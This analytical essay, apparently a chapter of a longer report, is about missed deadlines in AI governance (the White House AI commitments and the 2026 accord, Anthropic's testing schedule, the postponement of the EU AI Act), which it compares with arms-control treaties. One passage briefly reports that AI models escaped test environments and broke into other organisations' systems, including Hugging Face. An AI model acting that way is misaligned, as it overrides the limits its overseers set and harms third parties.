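METR's list shows whether a company has a framework, but not whether it does what it promised. One study tried to measure that for an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from sixteen AI companies in 2023 and 2024. These covered subjects such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. They had no deadlines, though the White House said the companies had chosen to undertake them "immediately".

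In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment to research on societal risks, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. They then searched what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator for which they found enough evidence. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

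The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent (25 of 30 points) and Apple came last with 13 per cent (4 points). The comparison is a little unfair to Apple, which signed in July 2024 and had five months to act before the search ended, while every other company had at least fifteen.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60 per cent. Membership may account for some of their lead, because three of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with other companies or having a forum for it. But those three can add no more than ten percentage points.

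The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent, or 8 points out of a possible 48, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences. A few of the signatories also hardly develop models at all. The low scores are therefore better evidence that companies disclosed little than that their security was poor, but without more disclosure, outsiders could not tell which companies had kept their word.

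Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion, suit the kind of company that makes it, and be verifiable by the public. Companies could, for instance, publish a report after six months on what they had done about each commitment.

### An accord that began without dates

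On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, because Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Government statements since then name SpaceX in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

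The whole document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
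- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The first layer includes a duty to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Three signatories had recently had such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had also reached beyond their test environments.

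The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the document, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them whether or not that happens.

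Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, was harsher. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure", she said, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The record of the earlier AI commitments is more mixed. Most of the Seoul signatories published a framework, and the companies in Wang's study could document about half of what they had promised. But the companies left the gaps unrepaired, as a critic of self-regulation would expect.

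### Five duties and two dates

The dates were announced on 3 December 2026, after officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five duties from the White House's statement. The last column of the table shows where a company could meet the date without doing much.

| Duty | Date | Room for interpretation |
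|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | A company may already have a team it can name |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | No date for the auditor to finish any work |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | The company chooses the later dates |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Standards may differ between companies |
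| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The company only has to "aim" for this |

None of the dates had passed by 6 December 2026, so there is no record of compliance to judge yet.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. This is partly true. In September, a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on all four layers. From January, it will have to say whether it has hired an auditor, and most people would accept a yes or no as an answer.

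All the December duties, however, only require companies to start work. A company can form a team, sign a contract with an auditor and publish a timetable without changing how it trains or releases a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention also set a date for starting, but followed it with milestones for how much a state had to destroy. Under the accord, any later dates will have to come from each company's own roadmap, much as the states that missed the convention's deadline chose their own planned dates for finishing the destruction of their chemical weapons.

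The order of the duties is also slightly awkward, because companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards that auditors need to audit against exist. This could work well if the auditors comment on the standards while the companies are still writing them. But a company could equally hire an auditor in December and give it nothing to examine until February or later.

The duty to hold a board review is weaker than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that the companies "will aim to have an independent committee" meet by the end of January. The plutonium agreement used similarly noncommittal verbs, so when both sides missed its first target, neither could easily accuse the other of a violation.

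The accord's deadlines follow only part of what Wang and colleagues recommended. The requirement to hire an external auditor is precise enough, but the one for "minimum internal standards" is too vague. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same duties as OpenAI, which mainly sells access to models. The published terms require no public report on what a company has done, apart from the roadmap each company must announce.

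### Who would judge a late company

The accord relies on each company's internal team, outside auditor and board committee to do the checking. The company appoints the team and hires the auditor, and the committee is made up of its own directors. Financial audits are commonly arranged this way too, but the accord has no equivalent of the law that requires those audits or the regulator that can punish the company or the auditor for a false one.

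The task force, officially called the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible within government. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run its working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The working group could ask each company in January what it has done, but the published terms do not authorise it to declare a company late, grant more time or impose conditions.

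It may also have little time to act. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last date in the accord, so a company that missed the January deadlines would be only days late when the task force was due to finish.

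In October the task force's leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning concerned incidents such as a model breaking into another system, and the leaders wanted prompt notification and proper repairs. They attached no penalty to the warning, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The FTC is the body most likely to impose a real penalty. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the Washington office of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency can enforce commitments such as the accord. The FTC Act forbids companies to deceive consumers, and a company that publicly promises an independent audit but never arranges one may have broken that law. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force and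 attended the December meeting, so he almost certainly knows what the companies promised.

It is less clear that Ferguson would use this power over a missed date. He has long opposed acting against AI companies before anyone has shown harm, and under his leadership the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. His tone changed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, reportedly about how they control AI agents and about incidents outside test environments. Hiring an auditor in February instead of December would be a much weaker reason to act than incidents like these, and failing to hold a board meeting that a company had only aimed to hold would be weaker still.

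Consumer law also differs from a treaty's procedure for late members. The FTC can investigate a company and seek an order against it, but nobody has to tell it about a missed deadline, and the other signatories have no say. If Meta failed to hire an auditor, Google could complain in public or dismiss its own auditor. Dismissing the auditor would leave everyone worse off, just as suspending the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been a poor answer to American delay.

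### Anthropic misses and relaxes its own timetable

Companies also set their own deadlines. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first of the frameworks in METR's list, committed the company to test its models for dangerous abilities at regular intervals, including at least once every three months while it kept improving them. The tests were meant to catch a model that had become dangerous before its safeguards were ready, so the interval mattered to safety.

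In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days late. This was one of several procedural failings it found in a review of its first year under the policy, and it judged that they had posed little risk. That month it also changed the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed staff to run tests often when they could have been making them more thorough.

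A three-day delay is trivial compared with those in the treaty cases, and the explanation is plausible, since a rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. Anthropic also behaved better than xAI the following year, because it reported its own lateness and explained the new interval. But Anthropic itself decided that the miss was harmless and that the deadline should be looser in future, and it needed no one's agreement to do so. Japan, by contrast, needs China's consent to each new plan for its abandoned weapons.

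A company's freedom to revise its policy has some value, because AI changes quickly and a testing schedule that made sense in 2023 could be wasteful or inadequate a year later. But outsiders can't tell from the new version alone whether the company has learned something or has found its promise inconvenient. Anthropic's reasons could be checked against its test results and staff records, most of which only Anthropic holds.

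### How close these promises come to a treaty deadline

The Seoul and White House promises do share some features of effective treaty deadlines. They name the companies and the dates, and several of the duties are easier to verify than disarmament because anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework. Tanker owners complied with the rule on separate ballast tanks partly because inspectors could easily check for them. The cluster of frameworks published around the Paris summit fits that pattern, as does the contrast with model weight security, where outsiders could see almost nothing.

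Unlike the chemical weapons deadline, the AI companies' deadlines have no legal force, but this difference may matter less than it seems. When the United States and Russia missed their deadline, no treaty member used a legal remedy against them. Regular plans, inspections and reports kept the pressure on them, beginning with an official statement that they had missed the date. Nobody has to produce a list of late AI companies on 1 January 2027. After the Paris summit, the six companies that had missed the deadline did not have to name a new date, so observers could not say how far behind schedule they were.

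There are also no rules for extensions. A company that needs six more weeks to find a suitable auditor has no way to request them and remain in good standing. It can hire someone unsuitable by 31 December, miss the deadline without saying so, or admit it is late and hope its competitors are too. The European Union's AI rules, whose dates legislators postponed in 2026, at least have a formal process for changing a date.

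Companies also gain more from delay than the late states did in most of the treaty cases. Japan gets no use out of corroded shells in China. A frontier developer can earn money from a model every month, and a framework or an audit may one day require it to hold a model back. The December duties avoid this problem for now because they cost little and restrict nothing. Companies would be more tempted to delay if the later dates in the roadmaps applied to controls that slowed a release. The promises allow companies to release models while a duty is overdue, so a late company could go on selling its newest model, as xAI did in the summer of 2025. Russia's CFC producers, by comparison, had to close their plants before they could collect most of their compensation.

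## The European Union postpones its AI rules

The Seoul and White House promises have no legal force, but the European Union's AI Act binds any company that sells AI systems in the EU and sets the dates when its duties apply. On 27 July 2026, six days before the largest group of duties was due to apply, an amendment took effect that postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems by a year or more. The European Commission (the EU's executive), several national governments and the organisations that write technical standards were late, but no company had missed a deadline. Companies needed the late work in order to comply, or at least to know how to.

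### A timetable in stages

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. The table compares the original timetable, from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, with the amended one in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duties | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
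| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The listed high-risk uses include hiring, education, policing and border control. The product category covers AI used as a safety component in goods that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Companies that provide either kind of system must manage its risks, document how it works and have it assessed against the Act's requirements.

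The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT models), so frontier developers gained no extra time for the duties that concern them most.

### The work that came late

Companies were waiting for four kinds of work, and all four ran late.

| Work | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | One in October 2026, the rest still in development |
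| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Naming of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Several states still late in February 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 |

The standards caused the most trouble. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), they missed the first deadline, and the Commission updated its request two months later with a new deadline of August 2025, which they also missed. The only standard to appear so far covers quality management. A company does not have to follow a standard, but if it does, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what a requirement such as adequate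 risk management means and be ready to defend its interpretation.

The guidelines were supposed to settle whether a given system counts as high-risk at all, an even more basic question. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* called the February 2026 delay the Commission's second missed deadline. The draft came out in May, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, less than three months before the duties were set to start.

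Governments were also late. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, they had until August 2025 to appoint the authorities that check products on the market. Six months after the deadline, Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that several had not yet done so. Companies in those countries would have had duties without an authority to supervise them.

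Late guidance did not always lead to a postponement. The Commission published its guidelines on the first prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes. The code of practice for general-purpose models came ten weeks late and left companies about three weeks to prepare. The duties for these models still started on time, although the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026.

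### Why legislators chose fixed dates

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this proposal tied the new deadlines to the standards. Once the Commission formally confirmed that standards or other support were available, companies would have six months to comply for the listed uses and twelve months for regulated products. If no confirmation came in time, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

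This mechanism addressed the actual obstacle. The duties would have started early if the standards were ready early, and the final dates would have prevented an endless delay if the standards were late. But a company could not have known its deadline until the Commission acted, and might then have had only six months to comply. The committees of the European Parliament objected that the arrangement lacked "legal certainty and predictability", according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. National governments had similar concerns, and Ireland called fixed extensions "essential" in written comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), where the governments vote on laws.

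Company experts sit on the committees that write the standards, so the trigger would also have given some companies a reason to let the work drag on until the final dates.

Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's final dates and dropped the trigger. SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) reports that Parliament wanted the delay so that standards and guidance would be ready, and fixed dates so that companies could plan. Companies therefore get the longest delay in the Commission's proposal, even if the standards arrive sooner. Dropping the trigger probably made little difference. To bring the first date forward, the Commission would have had to confirm before June 2027 that support was ready, and by October 2026 only one standard was ready.

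However, a fixed date does not ensure that the standards will be ready in time. Under the original plan, the standards were due about fifteen months before the duties for the listed uses began. To keep that interval before December 2027, the remaining standards would have had to be ready by September 2026. The new timetable is therefore already tighter than the old one was meant to be.

The Digital Omnibus does little to prevent another delay. Its preamble tells the Commission to have supporting measures in place "in due time" and to avoid further delays, but the Omnibus sets no date for the overdue standards. It does set dates for some other tasks. For example, the Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them, which would leave companies three months to use it.

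### A ban with four months' notice

The same law added a ban that took effect quickly. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not sell a system that is designed to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

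Legislators did not wait for supporting work on this ban, and the Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Without a standard, a ban on a specific kind of image is easier to understand than a duty to manage risk, but companies may still disagree about which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate".

The ban began on time, but a day later nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban. The Commission has also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

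### Was the delay justified?

Supporters argued that companies could not reasonably meet duties that had not been fully explained. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said industry had called for a delay because standards and guidelines were late. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* presented the new law as a step toward legal certainty and a more competitive Europe.

Companies can meet the duties without standards, because the requirements are in the Act itself and a company can show in other ways that it meets them. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards fail to appear, but those were late too. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for the rules on general-purpose models, and companies relied on the code of practice instead. The code was evidently enough for those duties to start, though high-risk systems are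 more varied and a single code might not have covered them.

A weaker version of the supporters' argument is convincing. Without standards, each company would have had to pay to develop its own interpretation of the rules, and perhaps pay again when the official standards came out. Small companies would have found this hardest.

Opponents replied that postponement rewards lobbying and penalises companies that prepared. There is some evidence that lobbying played a part. Rauer, who welcomed the delay, said of industry's request that "the lawmakers have heard that call". The Digital Omnibus also took AI in machinery out of most of the Act and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. But the standards were missing,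 as industry had said, so the delay was not necessarily a concession to pressure.

A rule about older systems strengthens the second complaint. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones afterwards. The Act always had such a rule, but the postponement moved the cut-off by sixteen months for the listed uses. A company that rushes an unprepared product to market in that period may avoid the duties for as long as it makes no significant design changes, while a more careful competitor that launches just after the cut-off must comply in full.

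This advantage has limits. Companies that update their software often may lose the exemption quickly, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whatever their age. Companies that prepared early have not wasted all their money, since the duties will still take effect. But the delay affects job applicants, students and others whom these systems assess, and they get nothing in return for waiting.

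### Moving a date and missing one

The Digital Omnibus was an amendment, which treaty members rarely manage to pass. It needed only a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so no single government could block it.

The EU postponed the deadline before it passed, so no company was in breach and no regulator had to ignore a violation. The United States, by contrast, was in breach once its chemical weapons deadline passed. The new EU deadline is public.

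The postponement came shortly before the August deadline. Talks between Parliament and the Council failed in late April 2026, and they reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of negotiation. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text was published on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* described as "the very last minute". Finland had asked in February for companies to receive notice well before August.

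If the talks had failed again, the original duties would have applied on 2 August, probably without the necessary standards and guidance, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* warned. Many companies might then have missed the deadline through little fault of their own, and regulators would have had to choose between penalising them and quietly not enforcing the law. Careful companies could not safely stop preparing until July, so they did some of the work required for the old deadline while uncertain about the new one.

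Amending the law also had drawbacks that deciding company by company would have avoided. Every company received the same extra time, whether or not it needed any, and none had to explain its delay or submit a plan, as a state must when it asks for longer to clear landmines. Reopening the text also let in unrelated changes, as treaty members fear will happen when they amend a treaty. These included the machinery exemption and a softer duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Governments also gave themselves an extra year, until August 2027, to set up the supervised test environments that the Act requires.

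The postponement may also make the new dates less believable. A company that ignored the 2026 deadline because it expected a delay was right, and it may expect the same for 2027. A future Parliament and Council could still agree on another delay, even though the preamble includes the aim of avoiding one.

### International targets without a treaty

Outside the EU, people have proposed non-binding deadlines for global AI rules. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit and how to enforce the prohibitions.

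That target will almost certainly be missed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the EU was still looking for partners for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and had failed to persuade President Trump. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hoped the new Democratic majorities in Congress would help but said this would take time.

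On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline is almost a year away.

Both targets are weaker than the AI companies' voluntary commitments, because the people who set the dates are not the ones who would have to meet them. If December 2026 passes without agreed red lines, no government will have broken a promise. The campaigners can publicise the failure but cannot ask any particular state for an explanation or a new date.

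## What the cases share and where they differ

When a party did owe something by a date and missed it, the outcome ranged from late completion to the agreement's collapse. The table compares eight cases. Its entries on gain from delay are rough judgements. The two AI cases fit the table less well than the treaties do, because the companies' promises are voluntary and the late parties in the EU were not the companies that received the extra time.

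| Case | Source of the lateness | Length of the slip | Gain from delay | Independent verification | Response | Who bore the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons (United States, Russia) | Mostly inability, partly earlier choices | 11 years; 5 years | Low: expense postponed | Yes | Extension, then accommodation | The late states; donors to Russia | Declared stocks destroyed |
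| Abandoned chemical weapons (Japan) | Disputed | 19 years so far | Low: expense postponed | Yes, for recovered items | Extension, then joint plans | Japan; people near the sites | Work continues |
| Forces in Europe (Russia) | Unwillingness | Over 6 years | High: troops in a war zone | Yes, by other members | Accommodation, then amendment | Russia's neighbours | Russia took part until 2007 |
| Landmines (many states) | Both | Months to over 17 years | Usually low | No; campaigners monitor | Extension for land, none for stockpiles | People near mined land; donors | Treaty in force, much land uncleared |
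| Plutonium (United States) | Inability, then a change of method | Start missed in 2007 and 2018 | Low: no military use | Never began | Amendment, then none | American taxpayers | Russia suspended it, then left |
| Ozone (Russia) | Mostly inability | 5 years | Moderate: sales and stockpiling | Partly: experts checked closures | Accommodation | Donors; Russian companies | Production ended |
| AI companies' promises | Probably unwillingness | 6 months for xAI; others still late after 10 | Potentially high | No | None | The public, if a model proves unsafe | 12 of 20 published a framework |
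| EU AI Act | Inability of regulators and standards bodies | 12 to 16 months | Low for them, higher for unready companies | Not needed: delivery is public | Amendment before the date | People the systems assess; early preparers | New dates from December 2027 |

Japan's response is the hardest to classify. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* distinguishes the Executive Council's 2006 decision, which changed the time limit under the convention's own rules, from its 2012 decision, which endorsed a plan Japan and China had drawn up at the Council's request. After April 2012, the Director-General still reported that the earlier deadline had "not been fully met". The later plans therefore look more like an accommodation of the missed deadline than an extension of it.

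### Good faith that others could check

A party that is visibly trying to comply gives the others little reason to retaliate. The American chemical weapons programme fits this explanation because the government kept building plants and inspectors counted what the plants destroyed. Russia's ozone case also fits because independent experts confirmed that seven factories had closed.

In the plutonium case, the United States spent heavily on its fuel plant, but this effort was not enough without proof that inspectors could examine. By contrast, everyone could count Russia's forces in the Caucasus and nobody thought Russia was trying to reduce them, yet Russia stayed in the treaty for twelve more years. Britain cleared no mines in the Falkland Islands for ten years and still received the longest extension available.

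Inspectors can count destroyed shells, but the count doesn't show whether a government could have gone faster. Koplow thinks the United States could probably have met the chemical weapons deadline if local communities had not resisted the destruction plants. In 2012 it was unable to do so, partly because of choices Congress had made years earlier.

Members face the same difficulty with Japan. According to the OPCW, both Japan and China gave the Council written reports on the work in early 2026, so members do not depend on Japan's account alone. But the two governments can draw opposite conclusions about Japan's effort. Xinhua reports that China contrasts the cut in the project's budget with Japan's rising defence budget, whereas Japan can point to a record year of weapons destruction.

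Visible effort explains how politely the others behaved better than it explains whether the agreement lasted.

### What a month of delay was worth

A party that could finish on time faces the same choice every month. Let *b* be the benefit of still having what it should have given up, including any expense it postpones, and *k* the cost of keeping it. Let *c* be the cost that the agreement imposes for each month of lateness, through reports, visits, lost aid or embarrassment. The party will delay as long as

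$$b - k > c$$

The left side is its monthly gain from delay.

Old chemical weapons leaked and needed guards, and Koplow puts the chance that either country would use them in combat at virtually nil. Keeping them was a substantial burden with little benefit, so reports and visits could be enough to get the countries to comply. Russia's armoured vehicles in the North Caucasus, by contrast, were useful throughout the war, and Russia faced almost no consequences for being late.

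The condition is a monthly version of Downs and colleagues' rule for punishments. They add that a punishment need not match the violation in kind or equal the harm to others, so a response everyone considers fair may be too weak to work.

Countries can keep even useless weapons to put off the expense of destroying them. START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, required such expensive methods for scrapping weapons that both sides avoided using them. Koplow describes how the two sides instead kept obsolete, unarmed weapons on their books, which was legal because both were well below the treaty's limits. Greece's old landmines may be similar. They have no obvious use, but the landmine treaty imposes no penalty for keeping them, so even a small saving could make delay attractive.

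Unlike a monthly penalty, a single penalty on the day of the deadline does not grow as the delay continues, so it adds no further pressure. The ozone donors kept up the pressure by withholding most of the money for closing plants until the plants had shut.

The gain from missing a deadline can also change after negotiators set the date. Members agreed to the flank limits four years before the war in Chechnya began, and Ukraine's mines, already overdue for destruction, became potentially valuable only after Russia invaded.

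The gain from delay explains how late parties were better than it explains which agreements survived. The United States got no military benefit from its delay on plutonium, but the agreement ended anyway because Russia had its own reasons to leave. The European treaty lasted for years even though Russia gained a lot from delay. The condition also doesn't apply to a party that cannot finish. A higher monthly cost will not make an untested plant work, though it might have persuaded the government to start building earlier.

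### Rules for overriding one objector

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the landmine treaty and the Montreal Protocol all allowed members to override a lone objector, and all three are still in force. The two agreements that needed everyone's consent did worse. Under the plutonium agreement, either government could block a solution. The new European flank map needed approval from all 30 states, which took a year, and the later adapted treaty never took effect because NATO members would not ratify it.

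This is the neatest match in the table, but it may be a coincidence. Both failures were also security disputes between Russia and Western governments, and a voting rule would not have repaired relations between them. A veto can be harmless when its holder wants the work done. Japan needs China's agreement to each new plan, and China has used its veto power to obtain more commitments rather than to end the arrangement.

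World trade offers some evidence from outside arms control. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade agreement until 1995, either side in a dispute could block the ruling. Downs and colleagues report that GATT members authorised sanctions only once. The United States imposed or publicly threatened its own retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT between 1974 and 1994. Under the World Trade Organization, which took over in 1995, a ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it.

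The trade record suggests that when members cannot act together, enforcement may fall to whichever of them is strong enough to act alone. But a voting rule does not remove every obstacle. The United States has paralysed the World Trade Organization's appeals body since 2019 by blocking new appointments.

### Preferring a damaged agreement to none

Sergey Batsanov, the former Soviet and Russian negotiator, told the Arms Control Association that members made the 2011 chemical weapons decision because they had little desire to punish the United States and Russia. He saw a "mature attitude" even among countries with "different degrees of love and hate" for the two.

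The explanation that members left violations unpunished because they valued the agreement fits nearly every case, which makes it hard to test. It is circular if the lack of punishment is the only evidence that they valued the agreement. NATO's behaviour after 2007 is better evidence. Its members kept giving Russia data and access for four years after Russia had stopped doing the same for them, which suggests that they hoped to save the treaty. Russia made no such effort to save the plutonium agreement.

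Members may also have held back because they had no punishment worth using. Downs and colleagues quote the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who argued that a state that stops complying in retaliation cannot direct the harm at one violator. Such retaliation hurts members that have kept their word, and may not hurt the violator enough to change its behaviour.

Downs and colleagues suspect that, at least in trade, political leaders keep penalties fairly low because they expect to want an exception themselves one day. That motive fits the landmine extensions but not the vote on chemical weapons, because most of the 101 states in favour had no such weapons to destroy.

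### Treaties that met their dates

Cases of missed deadlines cannot by themselves show why other parties meet theirs. The most useful comparison is with the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. START I limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with reductions due in stages after three, five and seven years. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 gave the two countries ten years to reduce their warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, and let them put the surplus in storage. Koplow calls such targets "generous" and finds that meeting them on time was never especially burdensome.

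Easy targets explain Russia's position under New START, because it already met most of the limits when the treaty took effect, but they explain the American position less well. In February 2011 the United States had 1,124 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and bombers against a limit of 800, so it had to cut 29 per cent. By March 2012 it had removed 84, while an even pace over the seven years would have required about 50. Russia's total rose from 865 to 881 in the same period, which was not a violation because the limits did not apply until 2018.

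The INF Treaty of 1987, which both sides carried out on time, is the hardest case to dismiss as easy. It also required each side to eliminate a large part of its missiles by an interim deadline of 29 months. Downs and colleagues doubt that earlier Soviet behaviour is the right yardstick. They write that nobody would judge NATO's effect by comparing Germany's conduct in wartime with its conduct afterwards. That analogy is less persuasive for the INF Treaty, because its final deadline fell in mid-1991, while the Soviet Union still existed.

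Some weapons were also simpler to destroy than others. Under the European treaty, states could cut, smash or blow up a tank, and they destroyed about 52,000 pieces of equipment in these ways. But the last American chemical weapons needed a largely untried method. A short deadline for dismantling missiles could therefore be more realistic than a long one for destroying nerve agent.

A treaty that most members find easy can still be hard for one of them. Downs and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the Montreal Protocol largely required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Russia still took five years longer than the treaty allowed.

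### Limits of the evidence

Eight cases are too few to separate four explanations, and these eight are not independent. Two concern the same convention, and Russia is a central party in four. Russian politics in the 1990s, when the country was short of money and fighting in Chechnya, may explain patterns that seem to come from the design of the treaties.

Historians and lawyers also write more about large, public failures than about a party that finished a few weeks late. Apparent success can be equally misleading, as when the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention appeared to meet its nine-month deadline because nobody was checking.

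States also decide which treaties to join. Rozei reports that Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2023, just as the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the landmine treaty. A state that expects to gain a lot from keeping a weapon may stay out and so have no deadline to miss. Members therefore gain little from delay partly because of which states chose to join.

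Negotiators also think about failure in advance. *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) studies how the prospect of non-compliance affects which kinds of international cooperation policy elites prefer. If negotiators avoid promises they expect governments to break, demanding treaties will be rare, and we will learn little from the surviving ones about how to enforce a more demanding agreement.

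Survival is a weak measure of a treaty's success, and the amount of work completed is a better one. Russia was still formally a member of the European treaty in 2022, but it had supplied no data for almost fifteen years. The landmine treaty is in force although Greece still has mines that are overdue for destruction. Judged by work completed, the plutonium agreement failed, while the chemical weapons deadline did well for declared stocks even though the United States and Russia missed it.

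### Would weaker states have been treated alike?

Power and capacity are hard to separate, because the strongest states often had the most weapons to destroy. Koplow doubts that negotiators could have given states with larger stockpiles more time, since governments would not accept unequal deadlines. The United States and Russia may have been late because their stockpiles were large, and escaped punishment because they were powerful.

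Treaty members were also patient with several weaker states. *The OPCW's Arrangements* reports that Albania, which had just sixteen tonnes of chemical weapons, told the Council two days before its deadline that it would be late. Albania suffered no penalty. In March 2012 the Council urged members to help Libya, although its new government had just declared weapons that Gaddafi had hidden. Large states do not always get the mildest treatment. The same article counts the trade conditions that ozone treaty members set for Russia among the few exceptions to their usual practice.

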